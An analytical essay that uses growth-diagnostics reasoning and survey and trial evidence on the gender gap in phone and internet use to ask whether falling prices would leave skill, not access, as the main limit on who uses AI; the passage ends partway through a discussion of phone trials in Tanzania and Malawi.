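# Will cheaper AI leave skill as the main limit on who can use it? The comparison with the gender digital divide

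## The claim, and what makes a constraint binding

The gender digital divide is the difference between women and men in access to digital technology, skill with it and what they gain from it. In a UNESCO publication, West, Kraut and Chew (2019) argued that phones, computers and connections had become so much cheaper that lack of skills had overtaken lack of access as the main contributor to that divide. Artificial intelligence is getting cheaper too, which raises the question of whether skill will also become the main limit on who can use it, for both useful and harmful purposes.

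The claim depends on what "main" means. A shortage can be large but have little effect, and even one with a large effect may have nothing to do with the difference between women and men. Separating these cases requires terms from research on the digital divide and from the economics of growth.

### Access, skill and outcomes

According to van Dijk's encyclopedia article *Digital Divide* (2017), early researchers on the digital divide mostly counted who had a computer and an internet connection, and compared the figures by income, education, age, gender and race. Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, expected such counts to become less useful as most Americans came online, and tested what people could do there. She drew a random sample of 54 internet users from the suburbs of a New Jersey county, sat behind each of them at a computer, and asked them to find five things on the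 web: local cultural events, music they could listen to, a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. She measured skill by whether they succeeded and how long they took.

Nobody had a time limit, and Hargittai encouraged people who wanted to give up to try again, but only half of them completed all five tasks. Ten people completed three or fewer, and 39 percent never found the comparison of candidates. Among the 27 who found everything, the slowest took about twelve times as long as the quickest. These people had working connections and were generally well educated (40 percent had a graduate degree), so the spread among all Americans online was probably wider. Hargittai called these differences in skill a second-level digital divide, and compared connecting communities to the internet without training anyone to handing out books without teaching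 people to read.

People with the skills to use the internet can still differ in what they gain from it. Someone can search for jobs online skilfully and still not find one. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, gave that name to differences in the tangible outcomes of internet use. A press release on their study from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2016), where Helsper works, reported that people of higher social status benefited more from being online, while disabled, retired and unemployed people and carers benefited least. A country can therefore close the gap at one of three levels and still have one at the next: access, then skills and use, then outcomes.

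Van Dijk prefers to think of a process with four phases: motivation, physical access, skills and usage. Two of his points also apply to AI. First, people have to keep renewing their physical access because hardware, software and subscriptions keep changing, so a person can have access to last year's technology but not this year's. Second, researchers disagree about where the process ends. Some expect nearly everyone to get access eventually, while others expect some groups to stay permanently ahead, with more advanced and expensive technology. This disagreement matters for AI because access to a free chatbot may be quite different from access to a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time).

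Van Dijk uses "access" for all four phases, which makes it hard to contrast access with skill. The UNESCO claim requires a narrower sense, in which access means being able to obtain and use a technology at all. That takes a device, a connection, a price the user can afford, and permission from anyone who can refuse it, such as a husband, an employer, an AI company or a government.

Skill here means the ability to operate the tool, knowledge of the subject, and the ability to judge whether the result is right. These do not always go together. Van Dijk separates skill with the medium from skill with the content, and reports that in performance tests younger people were better at operating the medium, while middle-aged and older people did better with content, provided they could operate the medium at all. West and colleagues borrow a three-tier scale that runs from basic operation through generally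 useful skills to the higher skills that let people do something new with technology. The higher skills can be scarce even where basic skills are common, so any claim that "skills" are the limit needs to specify the task.

### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the limit whose removal would raise an outcome most, given all the other limits as they stand. In development economics, the outcome is growth. Advisers had long given governments of poor countries lists of generally sensible reforms, but growth had often failed to follow. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that a government with limited political capital should look for the few obstacles whose removal would do most for growth, and start there.

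The constraint that looks worst may not be the binding one. Rodrik's lecture slides *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (2013) give the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. The tax may be the largest distortion in the economy, but abolishing it would change almost nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how a limit comes to bind. Suppose that 40 percent of people have access to a tool, 50 percent have the skill to use it, and the two are independent. Then 20 percent can use the tool (0.4 × 0.5). Giving everyone access would raise that to 50 percent, while giving everyone the skill would raise it to only 40 percent, so access is the binding limit, though not by much. Then the price falls, and later the tool becomes easier to use.

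| | Have access | Have the skill | Can use the tool | Universal access would add | Universal skill would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 20 points |
| After a price cut | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 45 points |
| After the tool becomes easier | 90% | 85% | 76.5% | 8.5 points | 13.5 points |

The price cut makes skill the binding constraint by a wide margin, although nobody has become less skilled. West and colleagues describe this pattern for phones and the internet. Hausmann and colleagues saw a similar shift in the binding constraint in the Dominican Republic, which grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms. As it grew, its weak institutions mattered more, and a banking crisis interrupted the growth in 2002.

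In the last row, neither limit dominates. The skill threshold is the least skill a person needs to complete the task with the tools available. The share of people with enough skill can rise because people learn or because this threshold falls. Phones became easier to use over the years, but AI might lower the threshold much further, since it can do part of the work that its user cannot.

The example assumes that access and skill are unrelated, but people with more education tend to have more of both. This doesn't affect which limit binds. If *a* is the share of people with access, *s* the share with the skill and *u* the share with both, then universal access would add *s* − *u* and universal skill would add *a* − *u*. The difference between the two gains is *s* − *a* whatever the overlap, so the rarer of the two binds. The overlap does change the size of the gains. If everyone who had access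 at the start also had the skill, 40 percent could already use the tool, universal access would add 10 points, and universal skill would add nothing.

Santos and Hani (2021) make the same point about whole economies in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. Skills hold back growth only when they are scarcer than the other things growth requires, so an analyst can't tell whether skills are the binding constraint by looking at them alone. The binding constraint may also be one the analyst has left out. Suppose that in the last row of the table only 60 percent of people are willing to use the tool, again independently of the rest. Actual use would drop to about 46 percent. Universal access would then add about 5 points, universal skill about 8, and universal willingness about 31, so an analyst who compared only price and training would miss the largest limit.

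The gains in the table leave out cost, and teaching half a population may cost far more than subsidizing its phones. Easing one limit can also tighten another. Hausmann and colleagues write the total effect of easing a distortion as its direct effect plus the sum of its effects on everything else that is distorted, and that sum can be negative. For instance, a tariff cut on parts can do harm if it draws more resources into an industry that a tariff on finished goods already protects. They recommend going by the direct effect where it is large, because the side effects are so hard to foresee. With AI, a company that sells a powerful model cheaply to everybody might put stricter limits on what the model will do, which would offset some of what users gain from the lower price.

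### Four tests

Nobody can observe what universal skill would add, so Santos and Hani look for signs that skill is a binding constraint. They use four tests from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008), a guide to recognizing binding constraints by their effects. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner called it a "mindbook" because it was meant to help analysts think about the problem rather than give them steps to follow.

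Scarce things that people badly want should be expensive, so prices can suggest which constraint is binding. Workers in both Brazil and El Salvador had little schooling by Latin American standards, but Hausmann and colleagues found that educated workers' extra pay was close to the highest in the region in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. Lack of education might therefore be holding Brazil back, while in El Salvador more schooling would mostly have lowered that extra pay. For phones, the test would compare what people give up for a handset and data with what they give up for help, such as a fee to a shopkeeper who installs an app or fills in a form. For AI, employers would pay a premium for people who get good work out of a model that everyone in the office can use if skill were binding, whereas people would pay unusually high prices for accounts if access were. For criminals, the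 test would compare the price of a way into a restricted model with the price of a specialist who knows what to do with its answers.

The relevant price is the implicit one, which economists call the "shadow price", and the posted price can be a very poor guide to it. Santos and Hani give the example that when banks ration loans, the official interest rate does not show how scarce credit is. Permission works like rationing. A woman may be unable to use a cheap phone because her husband forbids it, and an employee can't use a free chatbot that the company blocks. Where people lack permission, a fall in the listed price of phones or AI is weak evidence about access.

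A second sign is that the outcome changes when the limit changes. In El Salvador, money sent home by emigrants rose sharply, giving the country far more savings from abroad, but people saved less at home and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that lack of savings had not been the obstacle. Researchers could test phone use in the same way, by handing out handsets or cutting the price of data, then offering training, and seeing whether use rises each time. Random assignment makes the results much more convincing. This is harder with AI because the limits tend to change together. If a company releases a model that is both cheaper and easier to work with, and use doubles, either change could be the cause. A price cut on an unchanged model would be informative, as would a new interface at an unchanged price. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone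 can download, removes much of the company's power to refuse harmful uses. If misuse then hardly increased, lack of permission was probably not what had limited it, at least for models of that strength.

People also try to get round a constraint that binds, and how they do it depends on what they lack. People without access to a phone borrow one, share one or use one in secret, while those who have a phone but lack the skill ask a son or a neighbour to dial, read or type. In the case of AI, limited access would show up in shared passwords, connections disguised to appear to come from another country, and jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model does what its maker trained it to refuse. A brisk trade in ready-made instructions to paste into a chatbot, or people paying others to use AI for them, would point to a lack of skill. This test is better at finding constraints than at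 ranking them, since people may put great ingenuity into avoiding a small nuisance.

The last test, called camels and hippos, is that the activities that do well should be those that need least of whatever is scarce. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, a World Bank blog post, quotes Hausmann's illustration: of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Phones allow a fairly clean comparison, because a voice message takes more data than a text message but less literacy. Voice should therefore do better than text where skill is the binding constraint, and worse where the price of data is. With AI, a shortage of skill would favour uses in which anyone can quickly see whether the result is good, such as rewording an email, over uses in which a mistake can go unnoticed, such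 as reading a contract. Among harmful uses, it would favour fraudulent messages over anything that takes laboratory experience.

According to Hahn, Rodrik concluded from the camels that asking successful firms about their main problem can mislead. Hahn was not convinced, since a camel in the desert would surely still worry about water, but suggested that the limits on existing firms may differ from those that keep new ones from appearing. Surveys of technology use call for the same caution. People who use AI every day can report what stops them from getting more out of it, but finding out what keeps other people from starting requires asking those people, who may find it hard to name a skill they have never needed.

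None of these tests is decisive. Rodrik concedes that an analyst can never be sure of having found the right constraint, and that each signal depends on a model of how the economy works. He defends the method on the grounds that it forces people to show their assumptions. Anyone who recommends training as the remedy is assuming that skill is the binding constraint, and others can ask for the evidence.

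### What limits use and what causes a gap

All of this concerns how many people can use a tool. The UNESCO claim is about the difference between women and men, and the main limit on overall use may not be the main cause of that difference.

Suppose that 90 percent of men and 60 percent of women have access to the internet, and that half of each group has the skill to use it, independently of access. Then 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women can use it. Universal skill would raise those figures to 90 and 60 percent, and universal access would raise both to 50 percent. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, skill is the binding constraint on total use, because universal skill would raise the overall rate by 37.5 percentage points and universal access would raise it by 12.5. But unequal access causes the gap between men and women. Universal access would close that gap, while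 universal skill would double it from 15 points to 30 and leave the relative gap (the difference divided by men's rate) at one third.

Rodrik's maxim for studying growth over time, "A constant cannot explain a change", also applies to comparisons between groups. Something that women and men lack equally cannot cause a gap between them, although it can widen or narrow a gap that has another cause. If both sexes had equally poor access but women had less skill, access could limit total use while the difference in skill caused the whole gap.

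The distinction matters because the early evidence on skill looks much like the example. Hargittai found that many of her subjects struggled, but women completed an average of 4.19 of the five tasks and men 4.26, and women took 14.6 minutes in all while men took 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. With 54 people, she could easily have missed a modest difference, but van Dijk reviewed the series of performance tests that researchers had run by 2017 and reports no gender difference in any of them, even though men had rated their own skills higher beforehand. Surveys in which women say they lack the skill to go online may therefore be partly measuring confidence.

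This does not prove West and colleagues wrong, because Hargittai tested people who already used the web at least once a month, in one of the richest counties in the United States. West and colleagues are most concerned with women in poorer countries, many of whom have had little schooling or have never been online. Tests of established users cannot show whether lack of skill keeps more women than men from becoming users. Part of the evidence that West and colleagues offer does compare women's reasons for staying offline with men's. Another part concerns why poor people of either sex stay offline. However strong that part is, it can show what limits use but not why women use the internet less than men.

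## Whether cheaper phones and data left skills as women's main barrier

West and colleagues write that for years people assumed women would catch up with men online once devices and connections were cheap enough, because women have less money and financial independence than men. Prices fell, but women still lagged. West and colleagues concluded that billions of people could now afford to go online but didn't know how to benefit from it, and that women lacked the skills more often than men. They still considered cost an urgent problem, but thought skills had become a large enough barrier relative to cost that governments should redirect universal service funds, which mostly pay for extending networks, towards training.

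### The evidence behind the claim

In the Arab States and in Asia and the Pacific, women were about 17 percent less likely than men to use the internet, while the gender gap in digital skills reached 25 percent in some Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

The rest concerns the reasons people give for staying offline. West and colleagues cite a 2015 World Economic Forum report, which found that poor Brazilians stayed offline mainly because they lacked skills, rather than because of the cost. In India, it found that lack of skills and seeing no need for the internet were the main limits in every income group. According to a 2014 Internet Society report, people in several countries named lack of understanding, interest or time more often than cost or availability, even in countries such as Colombia, where subscriptions cost most relative to income. In a ten-country survey that the World Wide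 Web Foundation published in 2015, women were 1.6 times as likely as men to name lack of skills as a barrier.

The findings for Brazil, India and Colombia are about people in general rather than the gap between women and men, and in Latin America that gap was small. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, estimates that women there were 6 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2017 and 1 percent less likely in 2025. A Web Foundation chart reprinted by West and colleagues shows almost as many women as men online in Bogotá, Colombia.

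The ratio of 1.6 compares women with men, but it doesn't show how common lack of skills was as an answer. If 10 percent of men and 16 percent of women named lack of skills, the ratio would be 1.6, and cost could still be the most common answer in both groups and the larger cause of the difference between them.

A study in rural India, cited by West and colleagues, is more direct evidence that skill can be the limit. Most of the women in it who owned mobile phones could only answer calls. They needed their husbands' help to dial a number or read a message because they had not learned to read or use numbers. These women already had phones, so a lower price would not have helped them much. They lacked basic schooling, which takes far longer to provide than a course in using a phone.

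### Comparing the two gaps

The 17 percent is an average for whole regions, while the 25 percent comes from the worst individual countries, which nearly always look worse than an average. Some Asian countries had gaps in internet use far above 17 percent. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2021* (2021) found women 43 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet in Pakistan, and 41 percent less likely in Bangladesh. The measures and years differ, but among the worst cases, the gap in use looks larger than the gap in skills.

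The two gaps also overlap. Official surveys often infer skill from what people have recently done, such as moving a file between devices or installing software in the past three months. Someone without a device will have done none of these things and so will count as unskilled. Suppose that women in one country are 17 percent less likely than men to be online and 25 percent less likely to have done some basic task, both measured among all adults. Among people online, women would then be only about 10 percent less likely than men to have done the task (0.75 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.90). Most of the apparent skills gap would come from women being offline.

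West and colleagues also report figures from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which show the gender gap in internet use widening between 2013 and 2017. It rose from 11 to 11.6 percent worldwide and from 29.9 to 32.9 percent in the least developed countries. They offer this as a sign that gaps in skills were growing, although a page later they use the same kind of figure to represent access. Internet use depends on both access and skills, so it can't be evidence for one over the other. The ITU trend does count against the old assumption that women would catch up automatically as prices fell, but it doesn't show why they hadn't. Prices might have fallen far enough for men but not for women, families might have refused permission, or women might have lacked the skills.

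### The record since 2017

The trend that worried West and colleagues did not continue, at least for mobile internet, which is how most people in poorer countries get online. Each year, GSMA surveys people face to face in a sample of low- and middle-income countries and uses a model to estimate figures for the rest. It counts someone as a user if they have gone online with a phone, their own or someone else's, in the past three months. It reports the gap between men's and women's rates of use as a share of men's rate.

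| Gender gap in mobile internet use | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 25% | 15% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| South Asia | 66% | 35% | 41% | 32% | 25% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 36% | 35% | 36% | 29% | 26% |

The first and last columns come from GSMA's 2026 report and the others from GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025*. GSMA revises its older figures slightly between editions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

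A relative gap can shrink just because more people of both sexes are using something. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 23 percent of women used mobile internet in 2017 and 35 percent in 2025. Combined with the gaps in the table, these figures imply that men's use rose from about 36 to 47 percent. Women started lower but gained about as many percentage points as men, so the difference only fell from 13 points to 12. In South Asia, women were catching up. Their use tripled from 17 to 51 percent while men's rose from about 50 to 68 percent, and the difference fell from 33 points to 17.

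### India after the price cut

India's size gives it a large influence on the South Asian figures, and it also had the sharpest fall in prices. A new mobile network, Reliance Jio, launched nationwide in September 2016. It gave new users nearly six months of free internet and pushed down the price of mobile data throughout the market, according to Khaitan and Khetan, who use the launch as a natural experiment to study education.

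The evidence that West and colleagues cite for India dates from before data became almost free. Use then rose quickly, including among women, which would be surprising if lack of skills and lack of need had been what kept Indians offline in 2015. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of Indian women who owned a smartphone rose from 14 to 25 percent, while men's ownership rose only from 37 to 41 percent, according to the GSMA's 2021 report. The News Minute's *Women's internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain* reports a similar rise from the National Family Health Survey, a government survey independent of the phone industry.

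GSMA gives falling prices part of the credit. Mzekandaba (2025), in *Mobile internet inequality persists as affordability trips up progress*, quotes its head of digital inclusion, Claire Sibthorpe, as saying that South Asia's earlier progress "seemed to correlate with improved affordability", especially in India. But this is only a correlation, and other limits were changing too. The sharpest fall in the South Asian gap, from about 50 to 35 percent, came in 2020, four years after Jio's launch and during the pandemic. Computer Weekly reported that Sibthorpe also thought lockdowns had given Indian women a socially acceptable reason to go online, such as finding educational material. So social restrictions may have eased as prices fell. The share of Indian women who had heard of mobile internet also rose, from 19 percent in 2017 to 53 percent in 2020. Cheap data may have contributed to that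 rise, since people hear about the internet from neighbours who use it.

GSMA's *The mobile gender gap in South Asia is now widening* reports that women's progress then stopped in 2021, when their use of mobile internet in India stayed at 30 percent while men's rose from 45 to 51 percent. The article gives a reason to doubt that price had stopped being the main barrier, even though Indian data was still among the cheapest in the world. Among Indian phone users who knew about mobile internet but didn't use it, 14 percent of women and 7 percent of men said the cost of data was their biggest obstacle. The pandemic had hurt the incomes of poor and less educated women in particular, so data could become less affordable for them even if its price didn't rise.

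A handset is a larger expense than data, and it takes up a larger share of women's income. According to the 2025 GSMA report, an entry-level phone that can go online costs 24 percent of a woman's average monthly income in low- and middle-income countries, against 12 percent of a man's. GSMA's *How Jio is improving handset affordability and access for the underserved* uses the rule of thumb that a handset is affordable if it costs no more than 20 percent of monthly income, so the same phone is affordable for the average man but not for the average woman. Prices can therefore fall for years and still leave a gap between women and men, even if their skills are equal. In India, Jio has since sold a 4G phone for as little as 699 rupees (about $8), and women make up a larger share of its users than of Jio's earlier customers.

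### What people say keeps them offline

Much of the case for skills depends on asking people what stops them from using the internet, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. In the GSMA survey of 2020, literacy and digital skills came first and affordability second. In the 2024 survey, affordability came first. This change is weak evidence that price has become the main barrier again, because the two surveys are hardly comparable. The 2020 survey covered eight countries and put the question only to people who already used a mobile phone, which excluded many of those who couldn't afford one. The 2024 survey covered 15 countries, seven of them in Sub-Saharan Africa, and included people without phones.

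Both surveys left out people who had never heard of mobile internet. In India in 2024 they made up 38 percent of women and 26 percent of men, or roughly three in five of the non-users of each sex. The survey did not record what would have stopped these people from using it. Many of them probably have little schooling, so the Indian results may well understate the importance of skill, just as the survey of phone users probably understated that of price.

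Researchers also have to decide how to classify people who say they aren't interested. West and colleagues treat lack of interest as closely related to lack of skill, because people with little experience of a technology tend to underestimate its usefulness. That is plausible for some people, but others may have looked at what the internet offers in their language and reasonably decided against it. A woman whose family disapproves may also find it easier to say she isn't interested. GSMA puts such answers into a separate category called relevance. The classification of lack of time is even less settled. West and colleagues support the skills argument with an Internet Society finding in which lack of time appears alongside lack of understanding, while GSMA classifies it as an access problem, with poor coverage and family disapproval. A woman who lacks time because she does all the housework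 can therefore be counted as evidence for or against skills being the main barrier.

GSMA's "literacy and digital skills" category also combines four answers: difficulty with reading and writing, difficulty using a phone, lack of confidence with mobile internet, and too little help in learning. In most of the countries it surveyed, people named reading and writing more often than digital skills. Someone who uses the combined figure to justify digital training could therefore end up teaching people to use apps they can't read.

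Like the tests that van Dijk reviewed, a study of schoolchildren suggests that people's answers about their skill partly reflect their confidence. West and colleagues report that in a computer-based test of eighth-grade students in 21 countries, girls scored significantly higher than boys everywhere except Thailand and Turkey, where the difference was not significant. Yet in every country, girls were less confident than boys about advanced tasks. Similarly, the GSMA survey of 2020 found that women who used phones felt less able than men to learn a new activity on their own, but were almost as confident as men about repeating it once they had done it. Some of the women who name lack of skill as a barrier may therefore benefit more from succeeding at an activity once than from taking a course.

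Social rules are probably harder still for a survey to pick up. GSMA warns that people may not report, for instance, feeling that it would be inappropriate to spend money on a phone for themselves. In interviews for GSMA's 2021 report, a Kenyan research firm said that a woman who wants money has to say what it is for, while a man just buys the phone. Such a woman might tell an interviewer that handsets cost too much. A lower price might help her, but so would control of her own earnings.

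### Where women fall behind men

What people own and do is better evidence than the reasons they give. The GSMA's 2025 report tracks men and women through the steps towards using mobile internet. These are the shares of all adults who had reached each step in five countries in 2024, with men first and women second.

| | Know of mobile internet | Own a phone that can go online | Use mobile internet |
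|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 90% / 84% | 63% / 47% | 52% / 35% |
| India | 74% / 62% | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% |
| Bangladesh | 85% / 78% | 66% / 48% | 42% / 26% |
| Pakistan | 89% / 86% | 60% / 32% | 60% / 45% |
| Kenya | 88% / 84% | 60% / 54% | 55% / 43% |

In Nigeria, women trail men by 6 percentage points in awareness of the internet, 16 in ownership of a suitable phone and 17 in internet use. Most of the gap therefore appears between hearing about the internet and getting a suitable phone. India and Bangladesh look broadly similar, though women in India are already 12 points behind in awareness. In Kenya, however, the gap in use is twice the gap in ownership, so something else must be holding women back after they have a phone, whether the type of phone, the price of data or skill.

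Women who own smartphones are also almost as likely as male owners to use mobile internet. The figures are 87 percent for women and 90 percent for men in Bangladesh, and 86 and 93 percent in Uganda. This suggests that the handset is the main obstacle, but women who own smartphones are probably better educated and better off than women who don't, and someone who can't read has less reason to buy one. Lack of skill could be keeping some women from buying smartphones, and they would appear in the table only as women without phones. Only trials that give phones to women who would not otherwise have them can separate the effect of skill from the effect of owning a phone.

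Researchers have also compared women with men in similar circumstances. Hilbert (2011), in *Digital gender divide or technologically empowered women in developing countries?*, analysed surveys from 12 Latin American and 13 African countries between 2005 and 2008. Fewer women than men used digital technology, but after he controlled for employment, education and income, women were the more active users. GSMA, however, reports from its own more recent analysis that women are less likely to use mobile internet than men with the same education, income, literacy and employment. It attributes this gap to discrimination and social norms.

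The choice of countries may explain much of this disagreement. Hilbert's data did not include South Asia, where the gap has been widest and where families in some countries restrict women's use of phones. But neither result shows whether price or skill is the bigger barrier. Income mostly affects what a woman can pay, education mostly affects what she can do, and a job affects both. If the gap disappears when a researcher controls for all three together, women's worse circumstances explain it, but any of the three could matter most. Being a woman could still make a difference, since women often have less schooling and lower pay because they are women.

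### Where skill now limits women, and where price still does

GSMA's latest results do not support a general shift from access to skills as the main barrier. *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (GSMA, June 2026) again named affordability (mainly of handsets) and literacy and digital skills as the top barriers for people who know of mobile internet but don't use it. The relative importance of the two barriers varies greatly by region.

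India and Bangladesh come closest to the shift West and colleagues described. In 2024, literacy and digital skills were the top barrier there among people who knew of mobile internet but didn't use it. In India, 21 percent of these women and 12 percent of these men named reading and writing as their single most important barrier. In Bangladesh, 30 percent of the women and 17 percent of the men did. Since women named it more often, it could be a cause of the gender gap as well as a limit on overall use. The samples were small (between 41 and 259 people of each sex in each country), so the exact figures are uncertain. If the shift did happen in India, it probably came after Jio's price cuts, later than the evidence West and colleagues relied on. Any shift is also incomplete, because many more men than women own a phone that can go online.

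Pakistan shows why the comparison should include family permission. Literacy and digital skills were the top barrier there too, but more men than women named reading and writing as their main barrier (38 against 26 percent). Family disapproval was the main barrier for 20 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men. Illiteracy keeps many Pakistanis of both sexes offline, but the difference between the sexes seems to come more from family permission and phone ownership. Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*, reports that the gap in use fell from 25 percent to 8 percent in one year. The gap in phone ownership was still 27 percent, and 28 percent of the women who used mobile internet relied on someone else's phone. In the previous year's survey, only 54 percent of the women who borrowed a phone went online every day, against 91 percent of those with a suitable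 phone of their own. Because the 8 percent figure counts borrowers as users, it understates the remaining problem of access.

In most of Sub-Saharan Africa, cost is still the main barrier for women. Affordability ranked first for both women and men in all seven countries GSMA surveyed in the region in 2024. In Kenya, 60 percent of the women and 51 percent of the men named the cost of a handset as their main barrier, while 5 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men named reading and writing. Senegal and Tanzania had the same pattern, with women naming handset cost more often than men did, and reading and writing less often. In Uganda, men named handset cost slightly more often than women did, though women have less money to buy a handset.

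In 2025, women were only 1 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet in Latin America and 4 percent less likely in East Asia and the Pacific, so neither price nor skill can be causing much of a gap in basic use there. Men and women may still differ in what they can do online, and this difference can depend on age. West and colleagues report that in the European Union, young women were more likely than young men to have above-basic digital skills, while older women were less likely than older men.

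In some countries, both cost and skills clearly matter. Among Nigerian women who knew of mobile internet but didn't use it, 34 percent said their main barrier was the cost of a handset and 27 percent said it was difficulty with reading and writing. In Guatemala the figures were 40 and 25 percent. Many of these women probably face both problems, but a survey that asks for the most important barrier records only one. A woman who can't afford a smartphone and can't read may gain little from a cheaper phone alone or a course alone.

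## What happened when women were given phones, with and without training

Researchers have followed women in India, Tanzania and Malawi who received free phones. These studies come closer than surveys can to showing what a woman who lacks both money and schooling would do with a phone. A free phone removes the price of the handset, at least until it breaks. Some of the women also received training, which makes it possible to look at skill separately in one of the studies.

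### Free smartphones in Chhattisgarh

In 2018 the government of Chhattisgarh, one of India's poorest states, gave smartphones to more than 2 million rural women. Each household got one phone, intended for an adult woman, with a gigabyte of free data a month for six months. Reliance Jio, the network behind India's price cuts, built towers so that every eligible village had 4G. Barboni, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Hold the Phone*, measured the effects within weeks and again nearly five years later.

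For the early results, the researchers interviewed 1,696 married women and their husbands in 212 villages around the state capital. All of these villages were due to get phones, so the researchers chose at random which to visit just before the phones arrived and which to visit just after (17 days before and 19 days after, on average). Little else is likely to have changed in five weeks, so any difference between the two sets of villages is probably due to the phones.

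In the villages still waiting for phones, 21 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women owned a smartphone. In the villages that had just received them, about 38 percent of the men and 61 percent of the women did. But 98 percent of the women in the second set of villages had received a phone, so nearly 40 percent no longer owned it within a few weeks. About a third of the women said they owned no phone of any kind.

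The programme gave phones only to women, but it increased men's smartphone use more than women's, even as the gap in ownership reversed. Barboni and colleagues asked people whether they had recently used WhatsApp, taken photos or videos, or gone online, and combined the answers into an index. Men's scores rose by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and women's by 0.19, which increased men's lead from 0.39 to 0.55. Both sexes also made more calls and sent more texts, but the gap there stayed about the same.

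Skill could explain part of this. The husbands had 1.6 more years of schooling on average, and the women may have needed longer to learn. But men's opinions also changed. The share of men who disagreed that men have more use for a phone than women do fell from 31 percent before the phones arrived to about 23 percent afterwards, while women's answers hardly changed. Barboni and colleagues suspect that some men were trying to justify keeping the phones. Men may also have discovered how useful a smartphone was once they had one. Over the same weeks, both sexes became about 6 percentage points more likely to approve of married women using a phone without supervision, so the men weren't simply becoming more conservative.

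To measure long-run results, the researchers used the programme's eligibility rule, under which a cluster of villages qualified if its largest village had at least 1,000 people in the 2011 census. Clusters just above and below that line should be alike in most other ways, so the researchers compared those whose largest village had 1,000 to 1,099 people with those where it had 900 to 999. In 2023 they surveyed more than 20,000 men and women in 684 clusters, all outside the capital's district. Households in the eligible clusters were 56 percentage points more likely to have received a phone from the programme, but only 5 points more likely to still own one. Among households that no longer had theirs, 95 percent said it had broken.

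By then the programme had not measurably changed women's access to phones or their use of them. A small sample is unlikely to explain this. The share of women who used a phone of their own was 0.3 percentage points higher in the eligible clusters, and the margin of error rules out a rise of much more than 2 points. Only about half of the households there reported receiving a phone, so the rise among those that did would be at most about 4 points. Downloads were still 17 percent faster in the eligible clusters, but this hadn't helped women catch up with men either.

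But by 2023, 84 percent of households in the places without the programme also had a smartphone, and the average household there had 1.46. The study therefore shows that getting phones and 4G early gave women no lasting advantage over women whose families bought phones later, but it can't show how they would have compared with women who never had a smartphone in the house.

Smartphones had become affordable for most households, but only 23 percent of women in the comparison group had their own phone. When a phone from the programme broke, most families apparently did not buy the woman another.

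### Adding 45 minutes of training

*What Works to Close Digital Gender Gaps?*, a 2024 policy brief by Moore, Barboni and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of digital training in the same 212 villages near the capital. Women in small groups spent 45 minutes practising how to wake the phone, dial, answer a call, save a number and search the internet by voice. They took home a sheet of simple pictures as a reminder. Three years later, women invited to the training were just over 4 percentage points more likely than the others to have used a smartphone in the past month, and 4.6 points more likely to use a phone for advanced tasks, such as watching a video or browsing the web. They also had larger social networks and better mental health.

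Every village in this trial was eligible for free phones, so it tests what skill adds once women have been offered access. It is the most direct test of West and colleagues' claim among all the studies, and it offers some support. A single short lesson still had an effect after three years.

The effect was small. For every 100 women invited to the 45-minute lesson, about four used a smartphone who otherwise would not have. In the 2023 survey of the other districts, women were 13 points less likely than men to have used one in the past month. A 4-point gain would close about a third of that gap, if the effect were the same in those districts and men's use did not change. But such a short lesson is a weak test of how much lack of skill holds women back. About a third of the women in these villages could not read or write, and the lesson could only teach ways around this, such as voice search.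 Several years of schooling might have a much larger effect.

Other results from Chhattisgarh suggest that a phone alone leaves much of the gap in place. According to Inclusion Economics' *Does distributing phones close gender gaps in digital financial services?* (2025), 5 percent of women who had recently used a smartphone had used a payment or banking app in the past year, compared with more than 30 percent of men. Lack of skill is one possible reason, but women may also have less money to send, or husbands who handle the payments. Women whose husbands approved of their using smartphones were more likely to use digital financial services, but these couples probably differ from others in many ways.

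The Indian evidence doesn't establish that free phones failed and training worked, because the two results come from different districts and different comparisons. Caribou's *Can Phones Create Jobs?*, a review of 14 trials, comes to roughly that conclusion, saying that women kept up their use only when training came with the phone. In the long-run study of the phones, the comparison group later bought smartphones anyway, which would hide a lasting benefit of owning one. In the training trial, the comparison group presumably never got an equivalent lesson. That trial also had no group that received training without the offer of a phone, so it can't show whether training would have helped women who had nothing to practise on.

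### Phones against cash in Tanzania and Malawi

The African trials tested whether phones make poor households better off. In Tanzania, researchers randomly assigned women who did not own phones to receive a smartphone, a basic phone, cash or nothing. *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership* (Roessler et al., 2021) found that over thirteen months smartphones raised households' annual consumption per person by 20 percent compared with the group that got nothing. According to Caribou, basic phones raised it by 8.2 percent and cash by 6.5 percent. The cash was worth only as much as a basic phone, so the trial can't show that giving a smartphone was better than giving its price in cash.

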